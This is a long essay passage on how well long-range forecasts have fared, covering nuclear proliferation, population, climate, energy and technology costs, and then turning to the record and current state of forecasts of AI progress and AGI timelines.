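Because Iran came close to building a bomb, Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if it had. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance and the generalists 46%, so the specialists' advantage grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 on a standard measure of effect size. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had built bombs too. Everyone's scores became much worse (the specialists had given Saudi Arabia only 6%), but the advantage fell only to 0.36. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues write that a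 chain reaction of this kind would make the advantage "vanish fast", but their own test doesn't support that.

In 1997, the specialists put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years at 11%, while the generalists put it at 18%. Nobody used them, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Someone can therefore earn a good record on gradual change partly by giving low odds to upheavals, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether those odds were right.

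Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. They project that after a century the nuclear specialists would still score better than someone who always says 50%, while border forecasters would fall to that level just after fifty years. That level is easy to beat, since someone who always predicts no change also beats it until a quarter of the cases have changed.

### Why expertise helped with only one of them

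In *What is predictable?* (2024), his commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to *causal regularity*, or how reliably the same causes produce the same outcome. Every country that wants a nuclear bomb needs much the same materials, engineers and money, and a reason to accept the risk of sanctions or attack. But borders change through invasions, referendums, civil wars and collapsing states, for reasons that differ from case to case.

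Treisman expects expertise to help most when causes are moderately regular, because outsiders can also see obvious causes, and specialists have no useful knowledge where there is no pattern. The nuclear forecasts fit this expectation. When generalists put the chance of a country getting nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. Poast thinks outsiders underestimated how hard it is to build a bomb.

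Regularity can even make the distant future easier to forecast than the near future. Treisman found that higher income was strongly linked to countries becoming and staying democratic over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. He argues that development makes democracy more likely, but the change usually happens only after a disruptive event such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a new leader. Forecasters can expect such an event within twenty years even if they can't predict when it will happen.

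But it is easy to find an explanation that fits when there are only two topics to compare. Causal regularity is a more convincing explanation if it also accounts for forecasts outside Tetlock's study.

### World population

In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) put the error at 3.6%. The projection was far more accurate than the forecasts from RAND's 1964 panel or the 1960 doomsday formula.

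The Council found that the worst of the UN's later projections for 2000, made in 1968, was 7% too high. But Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports that no projection since 1968 was more than 5% off. Part of the difference is that the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000, which makes the old projections look less excessive. The 1958 projection may have been accurate partly by luck, because other projections from the 1950s were often more than 10% off.

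World population is easier to forecast than most things because it turns over slowly. By the World Bank's projections, about half of the people alive in the late 1990s will still be alive in 2050, when they will make up a third of the population. A forecaster looking fifty years ahead can therefore start from a count of people already alive and only has to guess at births and deaths.

Errors for individual countries also partly cancel out in the world total. The average error for a single country was 17% over thirty years, but some projections were too high and others too low. Poast cites population as an example of how badly long-range forecasts can go, which is fair for many countries but not for the world.

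In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over eighty. It had overestimated both births and deaths, and these errors offset each other, so its forecast of the total population was more accurate than the assumptions behind it.

Forecasters have found it much harder to predict when population growth will end. In 2019 the UN expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. Three years later it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. United Nations (2024) lowered the peak to about 10.3 billion, and the Indian news site ThePrint reports that the UN's estimated chance of a peak this century had risen from 30% to 80% in a decade. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The projected totals differ by only a few percent,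 but the population in 2090 is still growing in some projections and shrinking in others.

### Climate models and energy forecasts

Climate forecasts have also done well, although they depend on human choices that nobody can calculate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Some of the projections looked several decades ahead, and ten of the 17 were consistent with what happened.

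Each projection combined a forecast of how much greenhouse gas people would emit with a forecast of how the planet would respond. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The central scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988 projected about 50% more warming than occurred. This was largely because the team assumed too much methane and too many of the industrial gases that also damage the ozone layer, so they forecast the physics better than they forecast industry and regulation.

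Poast would like political forecasters to make conditional predictions of this kind. His example is John Mearsheimer, who in 1990 assumed that NATO would dissolve and warned that Europe would then return to war on a scale unseen since 1945. Since NATO expanded instead, Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested, because nobody has seen what Europe would do without NATO. Climate researchers, by contrast, can check their conditional forecasts by replacing the emissions they assumed with those that actually occurred.

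Forecasts of energy use have a much worse record. In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 of US energy use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters were far too confident. They hadn't foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Like world population, national energy use reflects the combined decisions of millions of people and depends on buildings and machines that last for decades. But higher oil prices changed nearly everyone's decisions in the same direction, so the forecast errors added up instead of cancelling out. Combining many decisions makes the total easier to forecast only if no common cause changes most of them at once.

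### How to put a range around a trend

The cost of many technologies falls by a fairly steady percentage each year. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) how far ahead anyone can trust such a trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed average amount, plus a random shock whose typical size is *K*. If a forecaster estimates the average from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is

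*K* √(*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the yearly rate, an error that grows in proportion to *τ*. Once the forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty about the trend matters more than the shocks.

Suppose a product costs $100 now, its cost has fallen by about 10% a year, the typical shock is 15%, and there are 33 years of data. These numbers are close to the ones Farmer and Lafond used for solar panels.

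| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37 | $13 to $106 |
| 25 | $8 | $1.20 to $58 |
| 50 | $0.67 | $0.02 to $18 |

After fifty years, the top of the range is more than 700 times the bottom. Even the top is less than a fifth of today's cost, so the forecast is still useful to anyone who only needs to know whether the product will become much cheaper. Farmer and Lafond's full version also allows for runs of good and bad years, which widens the range further.

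They tested the method on dozens of technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then. The errors grew roughly as the formula predicts. But these tests looked no more than twenty years ahead, so the last two rows of the table depend on the pattern continuing. The data also leave out failures like commercial fusion power, because a technology needs years of sales before it has a cost trend.

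Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from such models and from experts with the costs observed in 2019 for six energy technologies. The models did better, but nearly all the forecasts from both were too pessimistic, probably because government policy and growing markets had sped up progress across the whole industry. A forecast range that accounts for ordinary shocks can still be too narrow if the trend itself changes.

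### Fifty years of income

The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) estimated similar ranges for income per head, using a model based on data from 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Countries' incomes tend to move together over long periods, so the model uses information about each country to narrow the forecasts for the others. Even so, the ranges for the coming century are very wide.

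Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018) used an expert survey and Müller and Watson's statistical method to estimate how wide such a range should be for the world. Their median estimate for growth in income per head from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the same spread applied to the next fifty years and followed a bell curve, average income at the end of that period would most likely be about 2.8 times today's level. It would have a two-in-three chance of being between 1.6 and 4.8 times today's level, and a 95% chance of being between today's level and eight times that.

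That range is not wide enough to include a break. Growth of 10% a year for fifty years would make people 117 times as rich, which is about seven standard deviations above the median and practically impossible under a bell curve. Müller, Stock and Watson's data cover the world wars, the Great Depression and the long boom after 1945, so their model allows for changes that large. The data also include countries such as South Korea, which grew very fast while catching up with richer ones. But they start after the industrial revolution, and no country at the technological frontier has since moved to a growth rate several times higher. We should read these ranges as forecasts for a world without a break, and estimate the chance of a break separately.

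### Which regularities would survive AI?

Causal regularity explains these records fairly well. Forecasters succeeded when a few stable causes acted through something slow to build or replace, such as a generation of people or a weapons programme. They did worse when the causes varied from case to case, as with borders, or when the relationship they relied on changed, as with energy. The idea is less useful in advance, because a relationship can look very regular for decades and then change, as the one between energy use and economic output did in the 1970s.

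A change as large as transformative AI would affect each source of regularity differently.

| What the forecast relies on | Example | After a break |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas | Still holds |
| Slow turnover | Most adults alive today will be alive in 25 years | Holds for people, barring catastrophe, but software can be copied in minutes |
| Errors that cancel | World population | Fails if AI pushes most countries the same way |
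| A steady trend | The falling cost of a technology | Could steepen if AI takes over the research, or stop if some input runs short |
| Technical barriers and stable motives | The spread of nuclear weapons | Motives may last, but AI could lower the barriers |

The industrial revolution also left some regularities in place and ended others. People still took about twenty years to grow up, but the old link between population and wages disappeared within a few generations.

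World population is probably the safest fifty-year forecast today. Even if AI made everyone rich in the 2040s, there could be no more thirty-year-olds in the 2070s than there were children born in the 2040s. A catastrophe or a drug that greatly slowed ageing could still ruin the forecast. Economists also use population to estimate how many workers and inventors a country will have, but if machines do most of the work, even a correct forecast of ten billion people will be of little use for predicting how much the world produces.

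The nuclear forecasts are more fragile. Tetlock's specialists could give most countries low odds of getting nuclear weapons partly because a bomb is hard to make and a programme is hard to hide from enemies. If AI gave many governments the skills they lack, future specialists would need to reconsider countries that have been safe to ignore since 1988.

Climate researchers would be better placed on half of their problem. They could still calculate how much the planet would warm if an economy run by machines burned a given amount of coal and gas, but they would have no past economy of that kind from which to estimate how much it would burn.

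## How well has the progress of AI itself been forecast?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Soon after making that prediction, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this second forecast to his 1965 book, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, which would set the deadline at 1980.

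Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bold Simon was, because Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment and face-to-face jobs. But Simon was describing which jobs would be cheapest for employers to leave to people. He still claimed that machines would be *able* to do all of them, and in 1980 they were nowhere near able to.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years to develop. In 1962 his guess was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994 (give or take ten years), which was about fifteen years later than his first estimate.

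The most notorious forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the reporter of making up quotations. The reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% correctly expected them to take more than fifty years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser finds his reasons largely correct. Muehlhauser suspects that he might have believed the optimists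 after fewer than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40.

### Always twenty years away?

A common joke is that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested this against 257 AI predictions that researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

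Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts, of which 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They had expected this, because people get good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever had such feedback about human-level AI. They also found no support for the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

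The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for expertise. They seem to have used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and several others were therefore counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

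Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the predictors did for a living:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although some of them contain very few people. Researchers trying to build AGI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, but this doesn't show that they knew more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

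The collection has other problems. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, its staff removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and added a few predictions, which left 65. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of those came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so. The clustering at about twenty years is therefore better evidence about people who volunteer predictions than about AI researchers in general. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* reaches the same conclusion from the 1972 survey.

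A forecaster can keep saying "twenty years" without being mistaken. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give it even odds of arriving within the next twenty. But at that rate, the chance that AI would not arrive between 1956 and 2016 was only one in eight, so a long wait should lower the estimate of the yearly chance, as it does in Davidson's semi-informative priors.

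### Forecasters who expected too little

In recent years, forecasters have often made the opposite error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

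By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the average probabilities each group had given to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI's result on | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
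| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were far from independent, because much the same advance in language models produced them all. It is therefore fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

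The superforecasters and the experts both expected much faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. One possible reason for the contrast with AI is that AI companies can improve software without building chemical plants, though they do need data centres.

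Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

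The Institute's 2026 panel has also underestimated progress on tests. Its median forecast for AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, was 14%, but AI reached 33%. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had made predictions in mid-January about the software tasks AI would be able to do that year found by early March that one of them was clearly too conservative.

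Forecasters don't always err in this direction, even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose respondents expected the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Bolder claims have usually failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. The same source records a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but none did. So forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI on particular tests, while some enthusiasts still expect human-level intelligence much too soon. Both errors can occur together if AI gets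 good at what tests measure before it gets good at everything else.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding in early 2027, then takes over AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Its writers included many numbers so that they could check it later.

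AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the predicted and actual rates of progress on each measure. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the bug-fixing test by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
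| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |
| AI can complete much longer coding tasks | Either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |

The last entry has two values because the original graph contained an error. Progress was on pace with the model the graph was supposed to show, but well behind the curve readers saw. The overall figure also depends on how the forecasters combine their measures. If they average all 15 predictions separately, it rises from 65% to 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the forecasters consider less informative.

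A preliminary regrading in July 2026 gave about 75%, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which were among the worst misses, but also some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been accurate. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up.

Lifland and colleagues' predictions about politics and society for mid-2026 were less accurate. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story, the leading American companies were less secure than predicted, and polls showed that AI mattered less to the public than predicted. They call the last of these their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose the wrong poll.

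*AI 2027* has done well so far compared with the 1960s forecasts. It named measurable quantities, and most of them have moved in the predicted direction at an appreciable fraction of the predicted speed. The forecasters graded themselves, which calls for some caution, but they published their errors and the data behind the grades. The forecast's most important claims, about machines taking over AI research and what follows, concern 2027 and later.

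The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. The forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the series' eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

### How far one input can move a date

AI Futures has changed its forecasts a lot. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 as the central date for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

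In August the group adopted a method simple enough to work through by hand. Let *U* be the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The gain, *U* − 1, is assumed to double every *D* months. If full coding automation corresponds to a *U* of 20, the number of months until it arrives is

*D* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that *U* is 2 and *D* is 5. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other values, counting from August 2026.

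| Current speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | Mid-2028 |
| 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

The three dates are only three years apart, although one current gain is 75 times another, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. The assumption that the gain will keep doubling until it reaches 19 is more doubtful. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave almost the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for each, and the group admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed its existing views.

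A single wrong input can throw off a forecast, as an older model shows. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when companies would be able to afford the computing needed to train transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that AI software would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the actual rate a 243-fold one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input.

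The latest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress. This milestone is harder than an Automated Coder. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

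Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would put the AI-driven speed-up about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. However, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and two months earlier Anthropic had said in a safety report that it found no sustained doubling of its pace. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their conclusion. Since one uncertain estimate moved their forecast by more than a year, the next estimate may move it back.

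### What the current forecasts mean

Other forecasters give later dates, but they are predicting different things. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its figures in the table are from July 2026.

| Forecast | Central date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | 2027 | An AI company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game |
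| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a harder list, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car |
| AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers | 2042 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

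The Institute's date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Its experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. If it happens, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the year by which AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050. The superforecasters' date, on the same condition, was 2047.

The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but only in 2116 when it was about machines that could do every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should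 not be later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind and that the wording influenced their answers.

The choice of definition makes less difference in the other forecasts. Metaculus users place the two milestones about four years apart, and the December 2025 AI Futures model put superintelligence about three years after full coding automation. If the forecasters differed only by gaps of this size, the panel's date would be in the 2030s.

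Comparing forecasts with similar definitions is a stronger check. AI Futures also predicts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That milestone is about as demanding as the Institute's definition, and in one way more so, since a top expert is better than a 90th-percentile professional. Even the cautious December model put superintelligence, a still harder milestone, in 2034, sixteen years before the panel's date. Most of this gap must come from real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve, including how much it will speed up its own research.

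Some of the gap between the AI Futures forecasts and the panel's comes from their assumptions. Since August, AI Futures has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no new laws or agreements slowing it. A panellist who expects governments to intervene could agree with AI Futures about the technology and still forecast a later year.

### From next year's tests to the 2070s

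People who predicted the near future well in the 2022 tournament did not share a view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks, so nobody can use these scores to decide whose view of the year 2100 to trust.

This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless over longer periods. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen, may be too few to identify the best forecasters. The Institute also could compare short-run accuracy only with people's beliefs about long-term risks, because nobody will know for decades whether those beliefs are correct.

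Predicting an AI test score a year ahead is easier than predicting society because companies keep adding computing power and a recent trend usually holds for another year. Someone who simply extended the trend would have matched or beaten most forecasters in the tournament without any theory of intelligence. Using the same method over fifty years requires assuming that the trend continues, which people who expect a break dispute.

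The meaning of a test can also change once machines pass it. Some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Someone who shared this belief in 1957 and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997 would still have been badly wrong about the world of 1998. AI's gold medals in mathematics could mislead people today in the same way.

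Karger and colleagues found that people would still disagree about AI's economic effects even if they had a perfect forecast of its abilities. A forecaster's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, is therefore little evidence that their forecasts of economic growth are right.

The tournament's next group of questions, due in 2030, will be more relevant. They include the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The experts gave the last a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The answers will allow a first comparison of how well people forecast AI and how well they forecast its effects, though only over eight years.
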